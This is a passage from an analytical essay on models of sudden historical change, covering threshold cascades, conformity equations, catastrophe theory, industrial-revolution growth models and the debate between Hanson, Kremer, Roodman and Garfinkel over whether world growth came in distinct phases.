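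The economist Timur Kuran used such a model to explain the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. He argued that people under a dictatorship hide their real views, so nobody, including the government, knows how close the country is to revolt. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee 2012), an essay critical of cascade models, describes them as one of the most prominent approaches in the debate over the Arab Spring. Kuran's argument explains why revolutions surprise people, but it also means that nobody can measure the thresholds beforehand. A riot is also a weak model of a new phase of history because it is temporary, while the first farmers' descendants mostly kept farming.

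### Conformity and the magnet

A lasting change needs a second state that can sustain itself. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this at about the same time as Granovetter, using examples from pick-up volleyball to political revolution. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that one set of preferences can support several stable levels of participation. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) expressed the idea in a form close enough to the physics of magnets to be compared with it term by term.

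In their model each person chooses between two options, scored +1 for adopting something and −1 for not adopting it. The average score m then runs from −1, when nobody adopts, to +1, when everyone does, and the share of adopters is (1 + m)/2. A person weighs the private advantage of adopting, the pull of what others are expected to do, and personal tastes that vary at random. If expectations are correct on average, then

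m = tanh(b(h + Jm))

Here h is the private advantage of adopting, which is negative if people would rather not adopt. J is the strength of conformity, the extra benefit of doing what others do. b is large when people with the same incentives nearly always choose alike, and small when their random tastes differ widely. The S-shaped function tanh is the same one as in the magnet's equation.

The product bJ matters most. If it is below 1, each value of h leads to one level of adoption. If it is above 1 and h is not too far from zero, there are two stable levels and an unstable one between them. The table gives the percentage of adopters as bh slowly rises from −0.3 to 0.3 and then slowly falls again.

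| bh | Weak conformity (bJ = 0.5) | Strong conformity (bJ = 1.5), bh rising | Strong conformity (bJ = 1.5), bh falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4 | 82 |
| −0.1 | 40 | 5 | 90 |
| 0 | 50 | 7 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 18 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 97 | 97 |

When conformity is weak, adoption rises and falls with the incentive. When conformity is strong, adoption stays low until bh reaches about 0.21, then jumps from about 21 per cent to 96 per cent. If the incentive then weakens, adoption stays high until bh falls to about −0.21, then drops from 79 per cent to 4 per cent. This is hysteresis, as in the magnet. Between the two limits, a society can be stuck in the worse state. For example, when bh is 0.1, people are better off on average with 95 per cent adoption than with 10 per cent, but most people in the low state would be worse off if they switched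 alone.

A society can cross the threshold and still change slowly. Suppose that bh rises from 0.2 to 0.22, just past the limit, and that people respond in rounds to the adoption they saw in the previous round. Adoption starts at 18 per cent, reaches only 22 per cent after ten rounds and 30 per cent after twenty, then climbs to 93 per cent in the next nine. If a round is a week, the change is over in seven months. If a round is a generation of 25 years, perhaps a better guess for a way of life that children learn from their parents, the slow part lasts 500 years and the fast part 225. Crossing a threshold can therefore lead to centuries of change, and the record need not show a short transition.

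The equation is identical to that of the mean-field magnet in an external field. The product bh corresponds to the field divided by the temperature, and bJ to the ratio Tc/T. The critical value of 1, the two stable states, the hysteresis loop and the continuous transition all carry over. The continuous transition occurs when h is zero and bJ slowly rises past 1. A society split evenly between the options then drifts towards one of them, without a jump. At bJ = 1.1 the split is already 75 to 25.

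The mean-field equation is only approximate for the atoms in iron, but it is exact for a large population in which each person responds to the average. That assumption may be reasonable for voters who read the same opinion polls, but it is much less reasonable for Neolithic households, who knew mostly their neighbours. In a model with local influence, a new practice can take hold in one valley and spread from there. Random choices may also move a small group from one state to the other, but the expected time before this happens grows exponentially with the size of the group.

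J is hard to measure in practice. People in one place may act alike because they influence one another, because they face the same conditions, or because similar people chose to live there. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. Evidence that neighbouring villages took up farming together does not establish strong conformity if the climate improved for all of them at once.

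### Economies that change regime

Brock and Durlauf's model explains how people may switch between two existing ways of life, but not why the private advantage h changes or where the new way of life comes from. Growth economists have tried to explain both for the Industrial Revolution.

The best-known of these models is in Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's "Malthus to Solow" (2002). Producers can use either of two technologies. The Malthus technology needs land, which is in fixed supply, so each additional worker adds less than the last. The Solow technology needs only labour and capital and can expand without limit, but at first it is too unproductive to be profitable. Both technologies improve, but as long as everyone uses the Malthus technology, population growth absorbs the gains and wages stay roughly constant. The productivity at which the Solow technology becomes profitable therefore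 also stays roughly constant. Once the Solow technology passes that level, firms begin to use it, land matters less and less, and output per person starts to grow.

This resembles the crossing of two free-energy curves at the boiling point. But the model contains nothing like the surface energy of a bubble, so it has no hysteresis. If the Solow technology became less productive again, firms would return to the land at the same point where they had left it. The model's combination of slow and fast growth is close to the sum of exponentials that Robin Hanson fits to world output.

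The date of the transition depends on the model's assumptions. If the Solow technology improves by 1 per cent a year and begins at a tenth of the profitable level, the transition starts after about 231 years. If it begins at a twentieth, the transition starts after about 301 years. Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) point out in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution* that Hansen and Prescott also assume much faster progress in the Solow sector. Under that assumption, an industrial revolution must eventually happen, so the model explains the form it takes better than its cause.

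Oded Galor and David Weil (2000) added feedback between education and technological change. In their model, parents choose between having more children and educating the ones they have. Education is most valuable when technology is changing quickly, because it helps people adapt, and educated people speed up technological change. A larger population also produces more ideas. When the population is small, progress is too slow to make education worthwhile, so the feedback doesn't start. But small improvements still allow the population to grow over many generations. Eventually it is so large that the state without education disappears, as the low resting point does in Granovetter's bell curve, and the economy moves towards education and sustained growth.

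This model comes closest of the growth models to a tipping point. Its control parameter is population, and its order parameter could be education or the rate of technical progress. For a middle range of population sizes, both stagnation and growth can persist. If a plague cut an educated society's population below the level needed for growth to begin, its economy could therefore keep growing. The obvious objection is that Britain industrialised with far fewer people than China had. Defenders can answer that the relevant population is everyone who exchanges ideas, which may mean most of the world. But then the model explains less about where the Industrial Revolution began, and the critical population is harder to identify.

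Stern, Pezzey and Lu (2020) offer a more local explanation, based on coal. They divide the economy into one sector that uses wood and another that uses coal. The supply of wood is fixed, while coal is available in any quantity at a constant price. As the population grows, wood becomes scarce and expensive. Buyers turn to goods made with coal, workers follow, and inventors design machines for the sector where sales are rising. Better machines then make coal goods cheaper still. Unlike most earlier modellers, Stern, Pezzey and Lu do not assume that inventors make progress more easily with coal.

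Whether this always leads to industrialisation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between the two kinds of goods. At an elasticity of 4, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of wood goods reduces their relative sales by about 4 per cent. With the shares of energy and machines in production that Stern and colleagues use, the critical elasticity is 3.81. Below it, every starting point eventually leads to industrialisation. Above it, with a constant population, a dividing line separates starting points that lead to industrialisation from those where wood is so plentiful that inventors keep improving wood-using machines. In the latter case, coal use declines and growth in output per person eventually falls to zero.

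Stern and colleagues set the elasticity at 4 and chose four other parameters to fit six facts about Britain between 1560 and 1900. In the simulation, the share of labour in the wood sector falls from 85 to 4 per cent and coal use grows about 250-fold (it actually grew about 700-fold). Output per person rises about as much as it did by 1900, but too slowly before 1800 if the estimate that it doubled between 1560 and 1800 is right. With ten times as much wood, Britain begins almost twice as rich per person but barely industrialises, and 73 per cent of its workers are still in the wood sector in 1900. With a constant population, growth is extremely slow. Ten times the wood, a constant population and an elasticity of 4.2 together put the economy on the path to permanent stagnation.

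These results show that an industrial revolution need not be inevitable, even where coal is available. But they give premise 2 less support than they seem to, because the dividing line separates starting points. An economy that begins on the industrial side never crosses the line, and its growth accelerates over centuries without a break. The results are also sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody has measured for early modern Britain. Raising it from 4 to 4.2 alone makes output per person grow 16-fold by 1900 instead of roughly fivefold. The chosen value comes from an estimate for Sweden in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and it is only slightly above the critical value.

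Historians also disagree about whether coal was necessary. Gregory Clark and David Jacks argue that Britain could have imported wood from the Baltic for about twice the price of coal, with only modest effects on productivity. Pezzey and colleagues cite this argument and reply that such calculations leave out the effect of scarcity on invention. That is plausible, but their own model assumes this effect.

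### Telling kinds of abrupt change apart

"Phase transition", "tipping point", "cascade", "S-curve" and "singularity" lead to different expectations about what an observer should find at each stage of a change, but writers on history often use the terms interchangeably.

| Kind of change | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase transition | Stable large-scale properties; warning signs mainly if the transition is continuous | Many interacting parts change together, more sharply the more parts there are | A new phase, with hysteresis if the transition is first-order |
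| Tipping point | Slower recovery from small disturbances, unless a shock comes first | Feedback completes the change even if the cause stops growing | Another stable state, which persists if the cause is only partly reversed |
| Cascade | Little to see; the outcome depends on exact thresholds and on who watches whom | Each action triggers the next, in an order that observers can trace | A result of any size, which may not last |
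| S-curve | Growth at a steady percentage from a small base | Fastest growth halfway to the ceiling | Levelling off near the ceiling |
| Finite-time singularity | Each doubling is quicker than the last | The same acceleration, with no separate transition | The formula has no meaning past a certain date, so another process must take over |

An S-curve is the easiest pattern to mistake for a threshold. The standard version, the logistic curve, describes something that spreads at a rate proportional to both the number of people who have it and the number who do not. If it takes 24 years to spread from 1 to 10 per cent of a population, it takes about 44 more to reach 90 per cent. The curve has no threshold, and an observer who knows its ceiling can forecast the middle from the beginning.

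The conformity example with bh at 0.22 also gives a curve with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end, but its gains shrink for about eight rounds before they start to increase. An observer during those rounds would probably conclude that adoption was levelling off at around 20 per cent. Records that begin only in the steep part could not distinguish the two explanations. Evidence about the cause would help more, because an S-curve needs no change in incentives once the spread has begun, whereas here nothing would have happened if bh had stayed at 0.2.

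Unlike all the other thresholds, a finite-time singularity does not lead to a new state. The hyperbolic curve described earlier is an example, and some models of automated research produce the same shape if feedback is strong enough. The curve implies that the trend must end but does not show what follows.

The best test for a tipping point is often to see if the change outlasts its cause. If the cause weakens to its old level and the effect disappears with it, there was no tipping point, however sudden the change looked. Riots and fashions may fade while their causes remain, which suggests a cascade. Technologies are harder to test this way because people rarely forget them, so a lasting change may come from accumulated knowledge rather than feedback.

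### Catastrophe theory and its critics

In the 1970s a branch of mathematics seemed to offer a general account of sudden change. The French mathematician René Thom had studied how the resting states of a system can appear and vanish as conditions change smoothly. For systems that settle at the lowest point of some smooth landscape, with no more than four controlling conditions, he found that these changes take only seven basic forms. Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, named the subject catastrophe theory and applied it to subjects ranging from heartbeats to prison riots.

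The form that social scientists used most is the cusp, whose resting states satisfy

x³ = px + q

where x describes the behaviour of the system and p and q are the two controlling conditions. If p is negative, x changes smoothly with q. If p is positive, jumps are possible. At p = 3, for instance, a system in the lower state stays there until q rises to 2, when x jumps from −1 to 2. It returns only when q has fallen to −2, with a jump from 1 to −2. Near the critical point, Brock and Durlauf's equation reduces to this one, with p = 3(bJ − 1) and q = 3bh. The cusp therefore describes what the magnet and the conforming crowd have in common, and leaves out the atoms and the people.

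The British archaeologist Colin Renfrew used the cusp in the late 1970s to explain the collapse of early states such as Mycenaean Greece and the Classic Maya. In his model, x is the degree of central control. The two conditions are how much a society invests in its rulers' authority, for example through monuments and ceremony, and how close its farmers are to the margin of subsistence. Central control weakens gradually as farmers approach that margin if investment is low. If investment is high, the state survives hardship that would have prevented it from forming, and then collapses. Renfrew thought such a collapse might take about a century. He also ran the model in reverse to explain the sudden rise of states, which he called anastrophe.

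The model gives a reason why historians often fail to find a cause as large as the collapse, and why a state might not recover when harvests improve. But Renfrew had no measurements of either condition with which to place a real society on the surface. Thom's theorem classifies shapes only up to smooth stretching and bending of the axes, so it cannot determine the date or size of any particular jump.

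Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked applied catastrophe theory in *Nature* in 1977, objecting that modellers attached numbers to ill-defined qualities and applied a theorem about the neighbourhood of a point to a wide range of behaviour. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), they examined a model of war by Zeeman and Carlos Isnard. In that model, when both the threat to a nation and the cost of fighting are high, opinion splits between hawks and doves, and policy can jump from one side to the other. They concluded that the catastrophes in many such models only restate the fact that discontinuities exist, since the modeller chooses a cusp because behaviour jumps and then presents the cusp as the explanation.

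Defenders replied that the critics had focused on the weakest applications. The mathematics works well for buckling beams and for the bright curves of light in a cup of coffee, because physicists know the forces or the paths of the rays. Others tried to make the social applications testable. The physicist Robert Gilmore listed signs other than the jump that a cusp should produce, such as hysteresis and a middle range of behaviour that the system never shows. Loren Cobb developed statistical methods that estimate a cusp from data, so that researchers could compare it with an ordinary regression. The economist J. Barkley Rosser later argued that economists had rejected useful mathematics along with the exaggerated claims.

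These replies justify keeping the cusp as a hypothesis, but not using it to explain a single collapse. In the usual version of Cobb's method, a cusp with two measured conditions has eight adjustable coefficients. A collapse known only from its outcome provides perhaps three numbers: the level of central control before it, the level afterwards and the date. Some cusp will fit almost any three such numbers, so the fit is not evidence for the mechanism.

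The same is true of Granovetter's model. A researcher who knows the order in which people acted can give each person a threshold equal to the number who acted before them, and the model will then reproduce the event exactly. Granovetter called this procedure "tautological". It works even when nobody influences anyone else, as in Max Weber's example of people on a street putting up umbrellas when rain begins. The order in which they did so would yield a complete set of thresholds. Granovetter answered that the model has in effect failed if most people would act regardless of others, or would never act at all, but finding that out requires evidence beyond the order of events.

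David Dozier, whose 1977 dissertation Granovetter describes, attempted a stricter test with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. In 18 villages, he estimated how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics. He used those estimates to predict thresholds in the other five villages, and then used the predicted thresholds to predict the level of adoption. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than standard methods. When they explained slightly more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were almost exactly right. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period began. Still, the threshold model could have failed this test, and some versions did. Farming began independently in several regions, so archaeologists could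 try something similar by estimating a threshold from some regions and using it to predict what happened in the others. The Industrial Revolution has only one independent origin, so a model fitted to Britain cannot be tested on a second independent case.

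## Economic growth: distinct phases or one long acceleration

The growth of the whole world economy might show whether history has phases, which a single industrial revolution cannot. Premise 1 holds that a few brief shifts separate long steady periods, and Robin Hanson interprets the record of world output this way. The economists Michael Kremer and David Roodman interpret it as a single process that sped up over time. Both sides use much the same estimates, which are scarce and often poor, so much of the question depends on how far they can be trusted.

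### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) seems to be the first paper to fit a sequence of exponentials to world output. Hanson revised it several times, and the May 2000 version gives detailed results. It starts from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated past output from population figures, using the fact that most people long lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. These two points, out of 54 in the series, represent almost the whole history of hunting.

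Hanson's simplest model is a sum of terms, each doubling at its own fixed interval. All the terms exist from the beginning, but a fast-growing one can start so small that it makes no visible difference for most of history. The table gives the fit from the May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Becomes the largest term |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC |
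| (no name) | 58 | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 |

The average error is 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The three later doubling times hardly change between versions. Finney (2000), replying to Hanson on a mailing list, quoted a March 2000 table that has the same 860, 58 and 15 years but puts the earliest modes at 515,000 and 13,000 years. In the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) still fits four exponentials, concludes that each main mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, and uses this pattern to forecast another mode.

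The small error is weaker evidence for the four exponentials than it seems, because they have eight adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate for each, while a hyperbola has two or three. The estimates of ancient output are also uncertain by far more than 1.8 per cent, so such a close fit partly reflects the smoothness of researchers' guesses.

### How sharp is the break?

If an economy is the sum of exponentially growing sectors, neither its output nor its growth rate jumps. The growth rate of the total is the average of the sectors' rates, weighted by their shares of output, so it changes gradually as those shares shift. Suppose an old sector doubles every 860 years and a new one every 15. The ratio of new to old then doubles every 15.3 years. For the new sector to go from 10 to 90 per cent of output, that ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81 or 6.34 doublings, which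 takes about 97 years.

| Years from the crossover | New sector's share of output (%) | Growth of total output (% a year) | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −101 | 1 | 0.13 | 550 |
| −48 | 10 | 0.53 | 130 |
| 0 | 50 | 2.35 | 29 |
| 48 | 90 | 4.17 | 17 |
| 101 | 99 | 4.58 | 15 |

Neither sector ever changes its pace, yet the whole economy accelerates smoothly for two centuries.

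The real transition was slower still, which is why Hanson needed the 58-year mode. He could find no natural interpretation for it and thought it only stretched out the change from farming to industry. In his fit, the farming term falls to 90 per cent of output around 1530 and the industrial term reaches 90 per cent around 1970.

Hanson preferred a second model, which does without the extra mode. It combines an old sector x and a new sector y by the formula

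output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where a sets how abruptly one takes over from the other. At a = 1 this is the plain sum. A large a gives a sudden switch, and an a close to zero gives a very slow one. In the revision of May 2000 the doubling times are 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, with an average error of 1.7 per cent. The value of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew on it. With these values, the weight of industry in the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, and it reaches the halfway point only in 2020.

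Both of Hanson's models spread the industrial transition over more than four centuries. That is short compared with the six thousand years of farming before it, but not compared with what has followed, since industry has been the largest term for only about a century in one model and a few years in the other. The record therefore contains at most one long steady period with a brief shift at its end, while premise 1 requires several.

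The models can also be checked against their forecasts. When Hanson used only the data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output grew 37-fold. Extended beyond 2000, the sum of exponentials implies that output doubles in 15 years, and the preferred model implies about 13. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double.

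### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) describes a mechanism that could produce one long acceleration. Any number of people can use an idea at once. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a larger population produces more ideas, and all its members benefit. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas.

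In the simplest version of Kremer's model, the amount of land is fixed and output is A·Pᵅ, where A is the level of technology, P is population and α is less than 1, so each additional worker adds less than the last. If income per person stays at subsistence, population grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology. If technology grows in proportion to the number of inventors, at the rate gP, where g is a constant, then population grows at the rate gP/(1 − α). Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which makes growth hyperbolic.

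Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on dates and curves. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world. By 1500, the regions with larger populations had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa at the top and Tasmania near the bottom. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but there are only a few cases, and the regions differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in population.

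In the general equation, the growth rate is proportional to yᴮ, where y is population or output. B is zero for exponential growth and above zero for hyperbolic growth. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objected that Kremer's method adds random shocks at the end of each interval, whereas a plague or a lucky invention changes the level from which all later growth proceeds. Roodman let shocks act at every moment, as financial models do with share prices, and fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05). Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The median date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity is 2047.

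Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, whereas only about a fifth should if the model represented randomness correctly. The series is probably smoother than history was, because scholars filled the gaps between a few guesses with gentle curves.

Predicting the Industrial Revolution is a harder test of the model. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to output as high as that of 1820. Roodman took this as a sign that growth may come in episodes, and that the random noise in his model cannot account for all of them. But a 10 per cent probability is weak evidence against a model, and most statisticians would not reject one because of it.

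Theory gives the stable-dynamics view some support. Roodman shows that if technology, capital and population all depend on output, as they do in the long run, constant positive growth almost never occurs. The economy accelerates, stagnates or shrinks instead. Growth theorists get a steady rate mainly by assuming that something outside the economy grows steadily. Anyone who believes in long exponential phases therefore has to explain what kept the growth rate constant in each phase.

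Income per person in the United States has grown at about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820 without speeding up, which is awkward for Roodman. One explanation is that the loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. A report on growth by Open Philanthropy dates that break to about 1880. Roodman thinks the lull could also be temporary. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, he points to earlier slowdowns that ended in bursts of innovation.

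The two readings can also be combined. Jones's *Growth Over the Very Long Run* includes both the feedback loop between population and ideas and a change in institutions that let inventors keep more of the gains from their work. In Jones's simulations, the institutional change is the most important factor in the move to modern growth.

### How good are the early figures?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the fullest comparison of the two views. On the stable-dynamics view, one process drove growth from the first farmers to the twentieth century, and growth rates rose throughout, though unevenly. On the phase-transition view, the process itself changed around the Industrial Revolution, when some barrier fell or some new feedback began. Both views allow for rapid growth after 1800 but differ about the thousands of years before, so Garfinkel examined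 that earlier period.

The table shows growth in the population series that Kremer used. Since incomes hardly rose before 1500, population is a fair stand-in for output.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004 | 15,500 |
| 5000–3000 BC | 5 to 14 | 0.05 | 1,350 |
| 3000–1000 BC | 14 to 50 | 0.06 | 1,090 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12 | 570 |
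| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04 | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09 | 730 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21 | 330 |
| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.54 | 130 |

Taken at face value, these numbers fit the phase reading fairly well. With Roodman's exponent, population should have grown about six times as fast in the first millennium AD as between 5000 and 3000 BC, but it grew slightly more slowly than in that earlier period. From 5000 BC to AD 1500 the growth rate rose and fell without a clear trend, and the large changes came before and after that period.

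Garfinkel's regressions gave a similar result. Using data from 10,000 BC to 1700, he estimated that B lies between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes steady exponential growth. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most end dates, but only because growth was very slow between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that interval, the effect disappeared for end dates before about the Industrial Revolution. He also pointed out that any large, lasting rise in the growth rate makes B positive. For example, B would be positive for a population that stayed constant until 1700 and then grew at 2 per cent a year, even though its growth rate did not change within either period. Kremer's estimate for the whole period therefore cannot show whether growth came in distinct phases or one long acceleration.

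Garfinkel nevertheless had little confidence in his own result, because the data are so bad. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Nielsen (2015) is more confident, calling the data for the AD era exceptionally good because independent estimates for AD 400 to 1850 lie within 10 per cent of their average. But estimates can agree because scholars share sources and assumptions. Nielsen also gives a spread of about 30 per cent either way for AD 1, the date that matters most. In Kremer's series, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years between then and 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50 per cent higher, the doubling times would be 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth would have slowed.

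The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's draft, accepted this point. He added that discarding the doubtful data removes a sign of acceleration but also some of the best evidence against it, since growth between AD 1 and 1500 was slower than a hyperbola would predict. The remaining evidence is mostly the long-run rise and the well-documented surge after 1500, and Christiano thought that continuous acceleration explains both more simply.

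Roodman had a different complaint, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, meaning that the growth rate is strictly proportional to size. Growth accelerates without limit for any B above zero, so rejecting a value of 1 does not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed and said he had moved between the two definitions. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 does narrowly exclude Roodman's estimate, but he treated random shocks much more simply than Roodman did.

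Roodman's main concern was how modellers treat error. If a modeller says only that population follows some curve plus an error, every curve fits, because any difference can be counted as error. The claim becomes testable once the modeller specifies how the errors behave, for example that each is independent of the last. An S-curve that levels off in 1950 then fails, because actual population lies above it year after year. Roodman noted that Kremer had checked for this, while Hanson, Garfinkel and nearly everyone else had not. Garfinkel accepted the criticism but replied that he would distrust any conclusion about premodern growth that depended on the fine details of an error model. Roodman had himself admitted that, with such data, we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from an informal argument.

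### Garfinkel's case for a break

The figures were not enough to decide the matter, so Garfinkel gave five other reasons for leaning towards a phase transition. Christiano and Roodman disputed most of them.

Most economic historians see the Industrial Revolution as a break. Joel Mokyr, in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2005), calls it "a phase transition in economic history, in which the old parameters no longer hold". Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do things from knowing why they work. He argues that earlier inventions such as the water mill changed one industry and then progress stalled, because nobody understood the principles well enough to go further. After about 1760, science began to improve techniques, and better techniques gave scientists new instruments and problems. Robert Allen's explanation starts with prices. British wages were high and coal was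 cheap, so machines that replaced labour paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. The machines raised productivity and then wages, which made it worthwhile to invent more machines.

Both accounts contain feedback, as premise 2 requires. Allen's is easier to test because the price of labour relative to energy could serve as a control parameter, and historians have records of it. Mokyr does not name a quantity that passed a threshold. Christiano objected that Garfinkel was relying on a traditional story about revolutions while dismissing population estimates that were no more speculative. Garfinkel thought the objection reasonable and conceded that historians disagree about a great deal, but he answered that they draw on much more than estimates of output.

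Another reason was that the revolution happened in such a small place. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and a comparable level of technology, which is as much a problem for Kremer's theory as for Galor and Weil's. Christiano gave a similar reply, that the theory concerns the whole world and that a lead of a few centuries is noise over millennia. China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, and he thought an industrial revolution there within another 500 years quite likely. Garfinkel attributed that growth to maize and potatoes, which had come from the Americas and grew on poor land. He cited estimates that China's industrial sector halved between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge was probably temporary but kept his view of the longer run. His position is consistent, but it makes the theory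 hard to test, since an error of 500 years would not count against it.

For much of its history, South Korea's economy grew about ten times as fast as North Korea's because of institutions, not population. Garfinkel argued that if bad institutions can hold back growth that much, similar barriers may have held back every country before 1700, and removing them would look like a phase transition. Roodman answered that economists count institutions as part of technology, because they affect how much a society gets from its resources. Having more people and more separate societies also leads to more experiments with laws and customs that others can copy. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate the way inventions do. The Korean case supports him, since both states could see which institutions worked better and only one adopted them.

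Garfinkel also noted that economists can build models in which growth changes regime, as Day and Walter do in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. Such models show only that a change of regime is possible. Roodman said he had seen no simple equation that produces growth in episodes from the current state of the economy. Hanson's model does not, because it assumes that the seeds of industry were present two million years ago and took a long time to have a visible effect. Christiano argued that a model with more adjustable parameters must spread its initial probability over more possible versions, so each version starts out less probable and has to fit the data much better to catch up. Garfinkel accepted the principle but thought that the testimony of historians and the visible differences between farming and industrial economies count for at least as much as simplicity.

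Garfinkel's last reason for seeing distinct phases was that pre-industrial and industrial economies grew in different ways. In China between about AD 200 and 1800, growth came mostly from new crops, cleared land and wider markets, and only a little from machines. Nearly all energy came from plants, through muscles or fire, so the supply of land limited the supply of energy. Industrial economies escaped that limit and began to invent deliberately. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, because many separate causes would normally arrive at different times and produce a gradual rise. Garfinkel answered that, according to most historians, these changes did arrive within the same few centuries and helped to cause one another. That would be a good answer if historians could establish it, but whether the changes came together is still in dispute.

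Garfinkel concluded only that a phase transition is at least about as plausible as noisy acceleration. The alternative to a hyperbola that he found most likely differed from Hanson's in that each era was a disorderly mix of surges and declines beneath a rough ceiling on growth. The claim that this ceiling rose twice is weaker than premise 1 because it does not require steady growth within the long periods. It also fits the population table better than a clean exponential does.

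### Newer evidence

Recent work has focused on productivity, which reflects changes in technology more directly than population does. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor measure of productivity because they rose whenever plague made workers scarce. After allowing for this, the three economists find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth of output in the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land.

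Three and a half centuries of stagnation followed by growth looks like a change of regime, though it came earlier than the usual date and in two steps. The stagnation before 1600 is less decisive evidence of such a change than it seems. If world population doubled every thousand years and landowners received two-fifths of income, Kremer's mechanism implies productivity growth of only about 0.3 per cent a decade, or roughly a tenth over 350 years, which would be very hard to tell from zero in medieval wage records. A single country with a small share of the world's people may also have stagnated while others advanced.

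In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon questions whether growth within steady phases is exponential. He finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages. If it starts at 100 and gains 2.5 a year, it reaches 200 after 40 years, by which time its growth rate has halved from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent. In England, he finds, the yearly gain increased around 1650 and again around 1830. If he is right, the growth rate falls within each phase, contrary to both Hanson's model and Roodman's, and rises only at the breaks.

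Other researchers have tried to derive the shape of growth from the way inventions combine. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, while twenty tools can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. If a fixed share of pairs yields something new, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of tools, as on Kremer's curve, and larger combinations make growth faster still. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), by Roger Koppl and colleagues, uses this idea to model a single process that produces little growth for 200,000 years and then accelerates abruptly. However, Charles Jones showed in 2023 that if good combinations are rare enough, growth is only steadily exponential, even when the number of possible combinations rises rapidly.

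### What could separate the two views

The two accounts differ most over early farming. Suppose population doubled every thousand years in the first millennium AD. If farming was one steady phase, the population of farming regions should have grown at the same rate between 5000 and 3000 BC, or about fourfold in total. With Roodman's exponent, it should have grown by only about a quarter. Archaeologists could tell these apart without an accurate headcount, provided they looked at regions where people already farmed and did not mistake the spread of farming for population growth within those regions.

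Evidence from before farming is of limited use in deciding between distinct phases and one long acceleration. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to about 5,000 years ago, and he welcomes signs that complex tools and settled life appeared gradually. These signs are equally consistent with continuous acceleration. They are also hard to reconcile with his preferred fit, in which the shift from hunting to farming takes about 2,400 years.

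Productivity estimates for China, India and the Mediterranean, like those for England, would better show whether growth came in distinct phases or one long acceleration. A phase transition should appear as a break in each region, at different dates if the change spread from Britain. Continuous acceleration should appear as a faint upward trend in the average of many regions long before 1600, even if no single region shows it.

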